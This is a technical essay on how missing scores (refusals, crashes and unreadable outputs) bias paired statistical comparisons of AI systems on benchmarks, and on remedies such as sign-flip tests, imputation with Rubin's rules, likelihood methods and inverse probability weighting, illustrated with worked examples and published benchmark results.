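Of the standard categories of missing data, only missing completely at random (MCAR) guarantees by itself that the test on complete pairs is valid. In both cases with flagged items, the scores are missing at random (MAR), because whether A answers depends only on a flag that the analyst can see, yet the test is valid in only one of them. When scores are missing not at random (MNAR), the test is invalid if A declines items it would get wrong, but valid if a grader skips items that both systems got wrong.

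Choi, Dekkers and le Cessie (2018), in *A comparison of different methods to handle missing data*, found the same result in simulated medical studies. They generated studies of 1,000 patients, removed half the values of one patient characteristic, and estimated the effect of a treatment from the patients with complete data. When the treatment had no effect on anyone, the average estimate was close to zero, even if high values of the characteristic were more likely to be missing.

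The result changed when the treatment helped patients with high values and harmed those with low values. The average effect over all patients was still zero, but under both MAR and MNAR the estimate from patients with complete data was too low, because those who benefited most were the most likely to drop out of the analysis. The treatment effect corresponds to D in a comparison of AI systems, so dropping items is harmless if the gap between the systems is the same on every item, but risky if the gap varies with whatever causes scores to go missing.

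Most statistical software drops incomplete items by default, according to *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, so analysts may drop them without deciding to. The paper also explains that the resulting estimate is unbiased if the regression model is correct and the chance of missing data does not depend on the outcome variable. A paired t-test is a regression with D as the outcome variable and no explanatory variables. The relevant question is therefore whether missingness depends on D, not on either system's score alone.

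### What published comparisons do

AI researchers increasingly compare systems on the items that both completed. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe the paired analysis for inspect_evals, a collection of more than 70 evaluations that run in Inspect. In this complete-pair analysis, they calculate a score difference for each question "where both models were evaluated", then the mean difference, its standard error and a 95% confidence interval. They prefer it to an unpaired comparison of overall scores because it is more precise. It also ensures that both averages cover the same items.

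*ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models understand people's reactions to videos. In one task, a model explains in a sentence why a viewer reacted, and a second model grades the explanation from 0 to 5. Gemini 3.7 Flash returned nothing on 9 of the 200 items. The paper reports average scores from 2.610 to 2.910 when it uses every item scored for each model, and from 2.644 to 2.948 when it uses only the 191 items that all seven models completed.

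All six other models scored higher after losing those nine items. Their reported averages imply a mean of about 2.4 on the nine and 2.8 on the rest, so Gemini's blanks fell on items that were hard for the others. Averaging each model over its own items therefore flatters Gemini. Its lead over Qwen3.6-27B is 0.044 on that basis, but only 0.010 on the common items. (Neither lead is close to being significant.)

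In another task, models rate the intensity of several moments in a viewer's reaction. The score for each video is a rank correlation with human ratings, from −1 to 1. When the models rated each moment separately, Qwen3.5-397B had no complete result for 24 of the 250 videos. The researchers could not tell why, because their logs did not contain the raw responses or error messages. On the other 226 videos, Qwen3.5-397B averages 0.267, which is higher than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's average of 0.255 on all 250. But on the same 226 videos, Qwen3.5-9B has the higher average, at 0.288.

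The set of common items can also be smaller than a comparison needs. Zhao and colleagues calculate paired differences on the 226 videos that all seven models completed. On those videos, Qwen3.5-9B leads GPT-5 by 0.131, with a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.255. But both models have scores on all 250 videos, where the lead is only 0.078. If the spread is similar on the full set, the interval there would include zero, so missing scores from a third model have apparently turned a non-significant difference into a significant one.

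Neither model is missing any scores, so the drop from 0.131 to 0.078 measures the bias directly. The reported averages imply that GPT-5 was ahead by about 0.42 on the 24 excluded videos. Part of the shift may be chance, because 24 videos is a small sample and this is the most affected pair among the six models with complete scores. Still, an analyst comparing two systems should exclude only the items where either system's score is missing.

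Missing scores hardly matter in *EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of twelve recruitment tasks. The researchers tested twelve models on 8,336 items, and the only missing scores came from two refusals by MiniMax-M3. One refusal was in a task that involves sorting job advertisements by occupation. On that task, Claude Opus 5 leads MiniMax-M3 by 2.99 points if each model is averaged over the items it has scores for, and by 3.07 points on the 1,063 items they share. Counting the refusal as a failure lowers MiniMax-M3's score from 76.36 to 76.28. Yang and colleagues state that their paired intervals on tasks with missing scores describe the common subset.

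Few scores are missing, partly because the benchmark counts most badly formatted answers as failures. In one ranking task, GLM-5.3 returned an invalid list for 43 of 361 groups, and each received zero. Its average score was 84.92, about 12 points below Claude Opus 5's. If the benchmark had treated the invalid lists as missing, GLM-5.3's average would have been about 96.4, less than a point behind Claude's average on all 361 groups.

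Another task provides a rare opportunity to see what the missing scores would have been. The models had to judge whether a candidate suited a job and return the verdict in a structured format. The standard scoring program could read only 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 verdicts, but a more flexible program recovered all of them:

| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 237 of 872 | 27.2% |
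| Drop them | 237 of 298 | 79.5% |
| Recover them from the text | 611 of 872 | 70.1% |

If both programs read the 298 verdicts the same way, MiniMax-M3 was right on only 65% of the other 574. Dropping the unreadable verdicts would have raised its accuracy by more than 9 points, so Cov(C, Y_A) is clearly positive. That would bias a paired comparison with Claude Opus 5 unless dropping the same items raised Claude's accuracy by the same amount, in which case the two covariances would cancel. The averages in the paper don't show whether it did, but anyone could check with the benchmark's item-by-item results.

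Comparing two systems only on the items both completed ensures that their averages cover the same items, and it supports a conclusion about those items. To extend the conclusion to the whole test set, the analyst needs a reason to believe that the gap between the systems would be the same on the dropped items. That is plausible if a machine failed before either system started, but much less so if one system refuses particular subjects, because systems with similar overall scores often have different strengths.

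In *EHR-Bench*, for example, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are 0.25 points apart overall. But Claude leads by 2.99 points on recognising when two résumés are from the same person, while Kimi-K3 leads by 1.43 points on judging whether a candidate suits a job, and both differences are significant. If a filter had stopped either model from answering one of those tasks, the difference on the complete pairs would have been misleading about the whole benchmark.

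## What does the test still establish when scores are not missing at random?

When scores are missing not at random (MNAR), a paired t-test on the complete pairs can wrongly reject the hypothesis that two systems have equal means. The test remains valid for the stronger null hypothesis that the two systems are interchangeable on every item, both in their scores and in how those scores go missing. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the systems differ in some way, but not that one is more accurate.

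### Why symmetry survives the missing scores

Two systems are interchangeable on an item if swapping the labels A and B would not change the probability of any result. In symbols,

(Y_A, R_A, Y_B, R_B) has the same distribution as (Y_B, R_B, Y_A, R_A)

where R_A and R_B record whether each score exists. This puts no limit on why scores go missing. Both systems might run out of tokens mainly on questions they are failing, for example, as long as they do so in the same way.

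The swap turns D into −D but leaves C unchanged, because an item is a complete pair if both scores exist, whichever system we call A. So (D, C) has the same distribution as (−D, C), which means that among the complete pairs D is symmetric around zero and has mean zero. The t-test is therefore valid in large samples if the runs on different items are independent. This holds even when several items are about the same passage, because the argument applies to each item separately.

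In the earlier example, A and B would each score 74% on 1,000 items, and the t-test rejected about 98% of the time when only A declined half the items it would get wrong. If B also declines half the items it would get wrong, independently of A, the complete pairs include, on average, all 640 items that both get right, 50 that only A gets right, 50 that only B gets right, and 40 that both get wrong. Each system scores 88.5% on these 780 items, far above its true 74%, but the two still tie and the test's error rate is 5%.

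Symmetry also allows an exact test that works with any number of items. Under the null hypothesis, a difference of 0.3 in A's favour is as likely as one of 0.3 in B's favour, so every combination of plus and minus signs on the observed differences is equally likely. The sign-flip test calculates the mean for every combination. Its p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. If there are only five items and A wins on all of them, 2 of the 32 combinations are that extreme, so p is 0.0625.

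*Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) traces this test to the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1935 work and gives a short proof that its p-values are valid. For right-or-wrong scores, the test is the same as the exact McNemar test.

### A related theorem for randomised experiments

*Design-Based Causal Inference with Missing Outcomes* (Heng, Zhang and Feng, 2023) proves a similar result for experiments that randomly assign people to treatment or control. The null hypothesis is that the treatment affects no one's outcome. The proof assumes that the treatment can affect whether an outcome is missing only by affecting the outcome itself.

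This assumption allows scores to be missing not at random, as when a patient skips the final survey because she feels ill. The assumption fails if patients know which treatment they received and those in the control group lose interest. Heng and colleagues consider it most plausible in double-blind trials in which patients report their own outcomes.

If the treatment doesn't affect outcomes, then under this assumption it doesn't affect which outcomes are missing either. The data, including the blanks, would have been the same no matter who received the treatment. Researchers can therefore reassign the treatment labels at random, using the experiment's randomization procedure, and see how often chance alone produces a result as large as the real one.

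Researchers can also use the incomplete records by filling in the missing values with any prediction method. The predictions may use the treatment labels, so each time the researchers reassign the labels, they must discard the filled-in values and predict them again. Heng and colleagues call this "imputation and re-imputation". With enough reassignments, the p-value is exact for any sample size, even if the predictions are poor.

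A four-person example shows why the second step matters. Persons 1 and 3 receive the treatment. Person 1's outcome is 1, person 2's is 0, and the other two are missing. Filling each blank with the average of the person's own group gives person 3 a 1 and person 4 a 0, so the treated total is 2. There are six ways to choose two treated people. If the researchers fill in the blanks afresh for each choice, two of the six give a total of 2, so the one-sided p-value is 1/3. If they keep the original filled-in values, only the real assignment gives a total of 2, and the p-value falls to 1/6. The lower p-value is misleading because person 3 received a copy of person 1's value only by having the same treatment label.

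Heng and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated experiments with 50 and 1,000 people. Half the outcomes were missing, and whether an outcome was missing depended partly on its value. Over 10,000 simulated data sets per setting, re-imputation kept the Type I error rate at the nominal 5%, while methods that kept the filled-in values fixed had error rates well above 5%. Re-imputation also had more power than filling every blank with the median, because it used what was known about each person. Simple linear predictions usually worked best with 50 people, while machine learning did better in large samples with complicated relationships.

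*Don't Drop the Singletons* (Heß and Schmidt, 2026) shows that swapping treatment labels within pairs gives an exact test of no effect in paired experiments. The test allows missingness to depend on the outcomes of both members of a pair, observed or not, but not on which member received the treatment. The paper states that this condition permits data missing not at random (MNAR).

For confidence intervals, Heng and colleagues have to make the stronger assumption that missingness does not depend on the outcomes at all, because an effective treatment changes outcomes and could thereby change which ones are missing. The same problem arises with AI systems. In the first worked example, A scored 76% and B 72%. If each declined half the items it would get wrong, A's lead on the complete pairs would average 2.6 points (20/780) instead of 4. So when two systems decline items by the same rule, the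 p-value is valid for the interchangeability null, but the estimated gap can still be wrong.

### What changes when nothing is assigned at random

In a randomised trial, researchers give each person one treatment and know the assignment was random because they carried it out. In an AI evaluation, both systems attempt every item and nobody assigns anything at random. The sign-flip calculation is the same, but its only justification is the null hypothesis that A and B are interchangeable.

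Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, call this kind of test a "quasi-randomization test". They illustrate how it differs from a randomization test with an Australian trial that withdrew weekend health services from six hospital wards, one ward a month, in random order. Shuffling that order gave a p-value of 0.083 for a simple comparison of patients' lengths of stay. Six other tests shuffled patients' wards or admission months, which nobody had randomised, and all gave p-values below 0.003. But the wards had different specialties, so those small p-values could reflect differences between patients.

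AI evaluations avoid part of this problem because both systems face the same item, but the conditions of the two runs can still differ. If A ran on Monday and B ran during a server outage on Tuesday, the test might reject even if A and B were the same model. Evaluators can reduce this risk by running both systems over the same period and on the same kind of machine, and by choosing at random which one attempts each item first.

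### Has compression or a new server changed the model?

Interchangeability is a useful null hypothesis when a company compresses a model or changes how it serves it, and wants to know whether the new version behaves like the original. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, developed a set of tests for this purpose at Amazon. The main one is a one-sided exact McNemar test, which looks only for a loss of accuracy. They applied it to several versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, on 25,282 items from six benchmarks:

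| Change to the model or server | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command run again) | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different graphics processors | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |

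(The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed.)

Even an identical rerun changed 1.3% of the scores, because of rounding errors that can depend on which requests the server processes together. But about as many answers became right as became wrong, as the null hypothesis predicts. The 8-bit weights and the 8-bit cache changed similar numbers of scores, but only the cache produced a clear imbalance. On a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, the test detected a drop of only 0.29 points from the 8-bit cache (p = 0.025).

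Kübler and colleagues also run two other tests, one sensitive to a large drop on a single benchmark and one that combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. They report a degradation if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule could give a false alarm up to 15% of the time, so an engineer who wants to keep the false alarm rate within 5% should apply the Bonferroni correction.

For partial credit or repeated runs, they recommend the sign-flip test on each item's average difference. Trying every combination of signs would take too long, so their program draws m random combinations, counts the b combinations whose mean is at least as large as the observed one, and reports (b + 1)/(m + 1). Keeping the partial credit can matter. When they compared the 4-bit model with the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, the sign-flip test gave p = 0.00001. Converting the same scores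 to right or wrong raised p to 0.042.

Kübler and colleagues state their null hypothesis as equal accuracy. For a change that is supposed to be harmless, interchangeability is often a more natural null hypothesis, since a faster server should not make a model refuse or time out more often. An engineer testing for interchangeability can drop the incomplete pairs and still treat a rejection as evidence that something changed, even if both versions lose scores mainly on items they are failing. The change could be in the answers or in the missing scores, and either needs investigating.

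A non-significant result is less reassuring, because a harmful change may appear mainly as missing scores. Kübler and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model 24 times per question with its context limited to 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000. Its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 58.6% (p = 0.00001, the smallest value possible with 100,000 random sign combinations). If they had treated replies that reached the limit as missing instead of wrong, the complete pairs might not have shown much of this drop. An engineer should therefore also test for a change in missingness.

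### Testing whether missingness differs

Interchangeability is a poor null hypothesis for comparing products with different refusal policies, because we know it is false before seeing any scores. The test might reject it solely because of the refusals, as happened when only A declined items it would get wrong.

McNemar's test can show directly whether two systems lose scores at different rates. Instead of counting the items that only one system gets right, the analyst counts the items on which only one system lacks a score. If A alone lacks a score on 80 items and B alone on 10, the statistic is

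(80 − 10)² / (80 + 10) = 54.4

This is far above the 5% cutoff, so the systems clearly have different missing rates and are not interchangeable. An analyst who tests both scores and missingness, and would count a difference in either as evidence of a change, needs the Bonferroni correction here too.

The comparison of scores can be unbiased even when the two systems have different missing rates. For example, system A may refuse a topic on which the systems are equally good. Even when the refusal policies differ, an analyst can test the narrower hypothesis that the systems' scores are interchangeable on the items both answered. If refusals depend only on the prompt, the sign-flip test on the complete pairs is an exact test of this hypothesis.

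Medical researchers face a harder version of this question because they cannot fully identify the "always-reporters", the people who would report an outcome whether or not they were treated. *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (Chang and Yu, 2026) assumes that treatment affects reporting in only one direction. It calculates a p-value for every group of always-reporters that fits the data and uses the largest p-value.

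Equal missing rates do not prove that the comparison is unbiased. Suppose both systems would score 74% on 1,000 items, and A declines to answer half of the items it would get wrong. B never declines but loses a random 13% of its scores to a server outage. On average, 113 items lack only A's score and another 113 lack only B's, so McNemar's test shows no difference in missingness beyond chance. But A still leads by 5.7 points on the complete pairs, and the t-test rejects equal means about 97% of the time.

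The remaining scores can sometimes reveal such a case. In this example, B is right on only 38% of the items where A alone lacks a score, while A is right on 85% of the items where B alone lacks one. If the systems were interchangeable, those two percentages would be equal apart from chance. Similar percentages would not rule out such a case, though, because we still would not know how A would have done on the items it declined.

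## Can items scored for only one system be used?

If A crashes on an item that B answers, a paired t-test discards B's score on that item. Several methods can use such half-observed items. They usually make the comparison a little more precise, but most need stronger assumptions than the test on complete pairs. When refusals are selective, adding half-observed items can make a valid test invalid.

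### What dropping them costs

In the earlier example, two systems each score 74% on 1,000 items, disagree on 20% of them, and each crash at random on 10%. On average, 810 items have both scores, 90 have only A's, 90 have only B's, and 10 have neither. The paired t-test uses 1,620 of the 1,800 recorded scores.

The other 180 scores add little precision. A's score on one item minus B's score on a different item has a variance of about 0.385, compared with 0.2 for the paired difference D. The 90 scores for each system are therefore worth about 90 × 0.2/0.385, or 47, complete pairs. Even the best way of combining all the scores reduces the standard error by less than 3%.

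The gain is larger when few items are scored for both systems. With 200 such items and 400 scored for each system alone, including the items with one score reduces the standard error by 30%, as much as adding 208 complete pairs would.

### Tests for partially paired data

*Test Statistics for the Comparison of Means for Two Samples* (Derrick, Russ and colleagues, 2017) describes work on this problem going back to the 1970s. Lin and Stivers (1974) used maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They found no single solution that suited every case. Ekbohm (1976) compared their tests with similar ones of his own and found that the error rates were not always close to the nominal level. For right-or-wrong scores, *On Testing the Equality of Proportions in the Paired Case* (Ekbohm, 1982) recommends a generalisation of McNemar's test if the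 sample is not too small.

Looney and Jones (2003) proposed something simpler. They average each system over all the items for which it has a score, then allow for the overlap between the two sets of items. If A has n_A scores, B has n_B, and m items are complete, the statistic is

Z = (Ȳ_A − Ȳ_B) / √( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B − 2m·s_AB/(n_A·n_B) )

where Ȳ_A and Ȳ_B are the two averages, s_A² and s_B² are the variances of the scores, and s_AB is their covariance on the complete pairs. With no missing scores, this is the ordinary paired comparison. With no complete pairs, it is the unpaired one. In simulations by Derrick and colleagues, the test's error rate did not always stay between 2.5% and 7.5% at the 5% level. A similar statistic of their own, which uses a t distribution, stayed within that range when the two variances were equal.

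Amro and Pauly, in *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016), instead calculate two separate statistics and add them:

T = √a × (paired t) + √(1 − a) × (Welch t)

The paired t comes from the complete pairs. The Welch t compares A's average on the items scored only for A with B's average on the items scored only for B, and allows the two variances to differ. The recommended weight is a = 2m/(n + m), where n is the number of items with at least one score. This weight is the share of recorded scores that belong to complete pairs, so a is 0.9 in the example with random crashes. The square roots keep the variance of T close to 1, since the two parts are independent and a + (1 − a) = 1.

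The p-value comes from a permutation test:

1. Calculate T from the real scores.
2. For each complete pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two systems' scores.
3. Pool the scores from the half-observed items, shuffle them, and deal them back so that each system gets as many as before.
4. Recalculate both t statistics, including their standard errors, and combine them into a new T.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
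6. Report the share of shuffled results that are at least as far from zero as the real T.

The test is exact if such swaps and shuffles don't change the distribution of the data. Otherwise it is approximately valid in large samples, even if the scores are skewed or the variances differ. In the example with random crashes, if A truly leads by 76% to 72%, the combined test raises the chance of a significant result only from about 72% to 74%.

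*Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data* (Amro, Konietschke and Pauly, 2018) tests the two parts separately and rejects the null hypothesis only if both tests reject it. Because the parts are independent, the tests' significance levels multiply, so each test can use a looser threshold than 5%. One of the recommended rules (a = 0.9) requires a paired p-value below 0.067 and an unpaired one below 0.74. The looser thresholds help in small samples, where the extreme tail of a distribution is difficult to estimate. The disadvantage is that even a very small paired p-value is not enough if the unpaired one is 0.8.

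### Selective refusals can bias the unpaired part

These tests assume that scores are missing completely at random (MCAR), but Amro and colleagues note that their approach can also handle some cases of data missing at random (MAR).

A worked example by Derrick and colleagues shows why the assumption matters. Eight students took exams in both mathematical statistics and operational research, two took only the first, and six took only the second. The eight scored 13.4 points lower in mathematical statistics on average (p = 0.056). Among the students who took one exam, the average was 2.2 points higher in mathematical statistics. Looney and Jones's test, which uses all 24 marks, gives p = 0.023. But the students who took one exam averaged 84 in mathematical statistics and 81 in operational research, compared with 58 and 72 for those who took both. The exams were optional, and stronger students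 may have been more likely to take only one, so the marks are probably not missing completely at random.

An analyst comparing AI systems can make the same check. If A scores very differently on items that only A completed than on the complete pairs, the missing scores are not MCAR.

Suppose that A refuses 100 chemistry items, on which both systems would score 50%, and B refuses 100 law items, on which both would score 90%. Both score 75% on the other 800 items, so both have an overall mean of 74%. They also tie on the complete pairs, and the paired t-test has the correct error rate of 5%. But the Welch t-test compares A's scores on law with B's scores on chemistry. The gap is 40 points, which typically gives a t of about 6.9. Although the Welch t gets only a small weight, it makes the combined test of Amro and Pauly reject the null hypothesis about 63% of the time. Looney and Jones's test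 rejects it about 80% of the time. The multiplication-combination test has a lower error rate, about 7%, because it also requires the paired test to reject.

The reason is that the half-observed items bring back the differences in difficulty that pairing removed. If each system is averaged over its own scored items, the bias is

Cov(R_A, Y_A) / P(R_A = 1) − Cov(R_B, Y_B) / P(R_B = 1)

The two terms cancel if the systems are missing scores for equally difficult items at the same rate, but not if one system's missing items are harder than the other's. If only A refuses items, every item scored for only one system has B's score, so the Welch t cannot be calculated. Looney and Jones's statistic can still be calculated, but it has the same weakness as comparing two published averages that cover different items.

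### Estimating equations for right-or-wrong scores

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) are a form of regression for scores that come in groups, here one or two scores per item. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) uses them for a stroke study in which each patient received one ward round from a neurologist on site and another by video link. The study tested whether the video assessments were correct nearly as often as the on-site ones, within a margin of 5 percentage points.

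Applied to two AI systems, the method first models each system's chance of a right answer:

logit Pr(right) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 for system B, 0 for system A)

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The analyst then chooses a "working" correlation between the two scores on an item, which determines how the fit weights complete and half-observed items. In large samples, a "sandwich" estimate of the standard error protects against a wrong choice of correlation. Finally, the analyst converts the fitted values back into probabilities and subtracts one system's probability from the other's.

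Hengelbrock and colleagues say their method works when data are MAR, but they use the term more narrowly than usual. They allow the chance that an outcome is missing to differ between the two types of assessment, but not to depend on the outcome. System A may therefore crash more often than system B, as long as neither system's crashes are related to its scores. Under the usual definition of MAR, whether B's score is missing could also depend on A's recorded scores.

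The simulations used 10,000 data sets for each setting. With no missing outcomes or equal missing rates, GEE had error rates close to or below 5%. When the missing rates were 10% and 30%, its error rate reached 9.3% with 20 patients but approached 5% with a few hundred. A "hybrid" method that combines complete and incomplete pairs had error rates of almost 20% in some settings with unequal missing rates.

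The stroke study needed 507 patients for an 80% chance of success if no assessments were missing. If 20% of patients were missing one of the two assessments, a test on complete pairs would need 634 patients and GEE would need 590, again a modest saving (7%). Hengelbrock and colleagues expect all the methods they compared to be biased when data are missing not at random (MNAR).

### Why likelihood methods can handle MAR

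A mixed model describes each score as the sum of the system's mean, an item effect for difficulty that both systems share, and random noise. If B scores badly on an item that A has no score for, the model treats the item as probably hard and adjusts its estimate of A's mean accordingly.

Models fitted by maximum likelihood remain valid when scores are MAR, because the reason for the missing scores drops out of the calculation. Let y be the recorded scores, z the missing ones, and r the pattern of missing scores. The probability of the observed data is

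∫ p(y, z) × p(r | y, z) dz

If scores are MAR, r depends only on y, so the second factor moves outside the integral:

p(r | y) × ∫ p(y, z) dz = p(r | y) × p(y)

The first factor contains no information about the systems' means if its parameters are separate from theirs, so the analyst can maximise p(y) without knowing why scores are missing.

Suppose B is expensive to run, so an evaluator runs A on all 1,000 items but runs B only on every item A got wrong and half of those A got right. B's missing scores are MAR because whether each one is missing depends only on A's recorded score. If both systems would get 74% of all the items right, B appears to lead by 7.9 points on the complete pairs. In those pairs, B is right on 86.5% of the items A got right and 38.5% of those A got wrong. The likelihood method applies these rates to all 1,000 items, which gives B a mean of 0.74 × 86.5% + 0.26 × 38.5%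 = 74%, the same as A's.

The next table compares the methods in this case and three earlier cases. The systems are equally good in every row, so the correct gap is zero. Positive numbers are false leads for A, in percentage points. The likelihood method uses only the right-or-wrong scores.

| How scores go missing | Complete pairs | Each system's own items | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system crashes at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
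| B skips half the items A got right | −7.9 | +7.3 | 0 |
| A refuses flagged items, which are equally hard for both | 0 | +6.0 | +3.8 |
| A declines half the items it would get wrong | +5.7 | +11.1 | +9.1 |

With flagged items, the likelihood method does worse than dropping the incomplete pairs. Among the items A answers, A gets 87.5% of those that B gets right and 50% of those that B gets wrong. B gets half of the flagged items right, so the method estimates that A would score about 69% on them, but the true figure is 50%. The scores are missing at random (MAR) only if the statistical model includes the flag, and even then there are no scores for A on flagged items to fit it to.

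Mixed models also usually assume that the item effects and the noise are normally distributed. In simulations by Derrick and colleagues, a mixed model's error rate fell outside the range of 2.5% to 7.5% in some settings, even with normal data. For right-or-wrong outcomes, Hengelbrock and colleagues avoided mixed models because two scores per patient are often too few to estimate the patient effects reliably. They also needed the difference between population averages, whereas the model's coefficients describe the difference for a particular patient.

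### Filling in the missing scores

Imputation replaces missing scores with estimates. The simplest version fills in A's missing scores with A's average and B's with B's average, then runs the paired t-test as if no scores had been missing. The filled-in scores have no random variation but still count toward the number of items, so the standard error is too small. If each system crashes at random on 10% of the 1,000 items, the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis about 8% of the time. If each crashes on 30%, the error rate rises to about 17%.

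Multiple imputation fills in each missing score several times, with random variation. For right-or-wrong scores, Hengelbrock and colleagues used the complete pairs to fit a model that predicts one system's score from the other's. They drew slightly different coefficients for each imputation to reflect uncertainty about the model. They then calculated the probability that each missing score was a 1 and randomly drew a 1 or 0 accordingly. This approach relies on MAR and a suitable prediction model, so it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the likelihood method.

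Rubin's rules combine the results from M completed data sets. The final estimate of the gap is the average of the M estimates, and its variance is

V = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

where W is the average of the usual squared standard errors and B is the variance between the M estimates. Suppose that five completed data sets give gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 points, each with a standard error of 1.4. Then W is 1.96, B is 0.5, and V is 1.96 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 2.56. The combined estimate is 4 points with a standard error of 1.6, and the p-value is about 0.015. An analyst who ignored the variation between data sets would get about 0.004.

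Machine learning can predict missing values more accurately, but this does not guarantee a valid test. Ramosaj, Amro and Pauly (2018), in *A cautionary tale on using imputation methods for inference in matched pairs*, simulated small studies with 10 complete pairs and 20 half-observed ones, 10 on each side. All values were MCAR and the two means were equal. They filled in each data set five times, applied Rubin's rules, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. With normal data and equal variances, the Type I error rates at the 5% level were as follows:

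| Method | Correlation 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test of Amro and Pauly, no imputation | 5.4% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Linear regression with random noise | 4.1% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Real values borrowed from similar cases | 5.5% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| Random forest with random draws | 8.5% | 8.5% | 4.8% |
| missForest, run repeatedly | 20.1% | 26.0% | 30.2% |

(A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and missForest is a popular program that uses one to fill in missing values.)

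Repeated missForest had the smallest prediction errors in every setting but also the highest error rates in this table. It fills each blank with a best guess, which is an average and so varies less than real data. Running it again gives nearly the same guess, so B is small and Rubin's rules add too little to the variance. The error rate was still between 11% and 16% even with more than 1,500 pairs. An analyst who asks a language model to predict missing scores could make the same mistake, however good the predictions are.

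The permutation test was usually more powerful than the two imputation methods that kept the error rate near 5%. At a correlation of 0.5, it detected a difference of half a standard deviation 44% of the time, compared with 30% for regression with noise and 35% for borrowed values. But the permutation test's error rate rose to almost 10% in some settings with skewed data and unequal variances.

Ramosaj and colleagues also tried the methods on breast cancer data from 112 patients. For the gene TP53, the ordinary paired t-test on the full data gave p = 0.153. After they deleted some values at random, repeated missForest gave p = 0.011, while the other methods gave between 0.041 and 0.056. All of these p-values are lower than the one from the full data, so the particular values deleted must explain part of the drop, but the drop was largest with missForest.

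### Borrowing information from other systems

Benchmarks often have scores for dozens of systems, which can help fill gaps in a comparison of two. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to rank language systems when some had not attempted every task. For each task or item, the method considers every complete ranking that agrees with the recorded scores. If system 1 beats system 2 and system 3 has no score, there are three such rankings, with system 3 first, second or last. System 3 therefore gets one third of a win over system 1 and two thirds of a win over system 2. The final ranking is based on the sum of these fractions over all tasks or items.

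With only two systems, the method gives each of them half a win on an item scored for only one, so such items don't help show which system is better. With more systems, a missing score gets a middle rank on average, which helps a system that skips tasks it would have failed. Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores at random and found that its rankings changed less than rankings based on averages. This is good evidence for using the method when data are MCAR, but not when systems refuse tasks selectively.

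A more recent approach uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, model the chance that system i answers item j correctly as

1 / (1 + exp(−(d_j × θ_i + e_j)))

where θ_i is the system's ability, e_j is how easy the item is, and d_j is how well it separates strong systems from weak ones. The fit simply leaves out the missing cells. If many other systems have answered an item, the model knows roughly how hard it is and can give A proper credit for answering it, even if B has no score. This largely solves the problem of comparing systems on different items, provided that a single number describes each system's ability. If A refuses biology questions and is unusually good or bad at biology, its estimated ability will not reflect that.

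Qu and colleagues simulated 1,000 language models answering 1,000 items, with three patterns of missing scores:

- For MCAR, they deleted up to 80% of scores at random.
- For MAR, they made a missing score more likely for models and items later in the list.
- For MNAR, they chose some items at random and deleted every wrong answer to them.

Their method ranked the models' abilities well under all three patterns, while mirt, an established program for item response models, failed to produce estimates under MNAR. The good result under MNAR may partly reflect how they deleted the scores. When every remaining answer to an item is correct, the item appears very easy and has little influence on the ranking. They also applied the same deletion rule to every model, so the simulation did not cover a case in which A declines questions it would get wrong and B answers everything.

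The study measured how accurately the method recovered abilities and item features, not how often a test would falsely declare two equal models different. An accurate ranking of 1,000 models can still place one of two equally good models above the other, and, as with missForest, accurate estimates do not guarantee valid p-values. Qu and colleagues also cite safety refusals as one reason for simulating MCAR data, but Claude Fable 5's refusals depended heavily on the subject of the task.

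## Can information about the items correct the test?

Information about the items can correct the test if it explains which scores are missing and if some complete pairs remain among every kind of item. The complete pairs can then represent similar items that lack a score. This doesn't work when a system refuses every item in a subject. Scoring a random sample of the missing items is more reliable, where possible.

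### Inverse probability weighting

Take the earlier case in which a safety filter flags 200 of 1,000 items. A scores 0.78 on the 800 ordinary items and would score 0.58 on the flagged ones, while B scores 0.80 and 0.50, so both have a true mean of 0.74. This time A refuses only 60% of the flagged items, chosen at random. The complete pairs are the 800 ordinary items, where A is 2 points worse, and 80 flagged items, where it is 8 points better. The expected gap is

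(800 × (−0.02) + 80 × 0.08) / 880 = −0.011

or −1.1 points, although the systems are equally good. If they disagree on 20% of items, the paired t-test rejects the null hypothesis about 11% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 items it does so about 63% of the time.

The gap is wrong because flagged items make up 20% of the test set but only 9% of the complete pairs. Inverse probability weighting restores their share. Let X be what the analyst knows about every item, and let π(X) be the chance that an item with those features is a complete pair. Each complete pair then counts 1/π(X) times. Here X is the flag, and π is 1 for ordinary items and 0.4 for flagged ones, so each flagged pair counts 2.5 times:

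(800 × (−0.02) + 80 × 2.5 × 0.08) / 1,000 = 0

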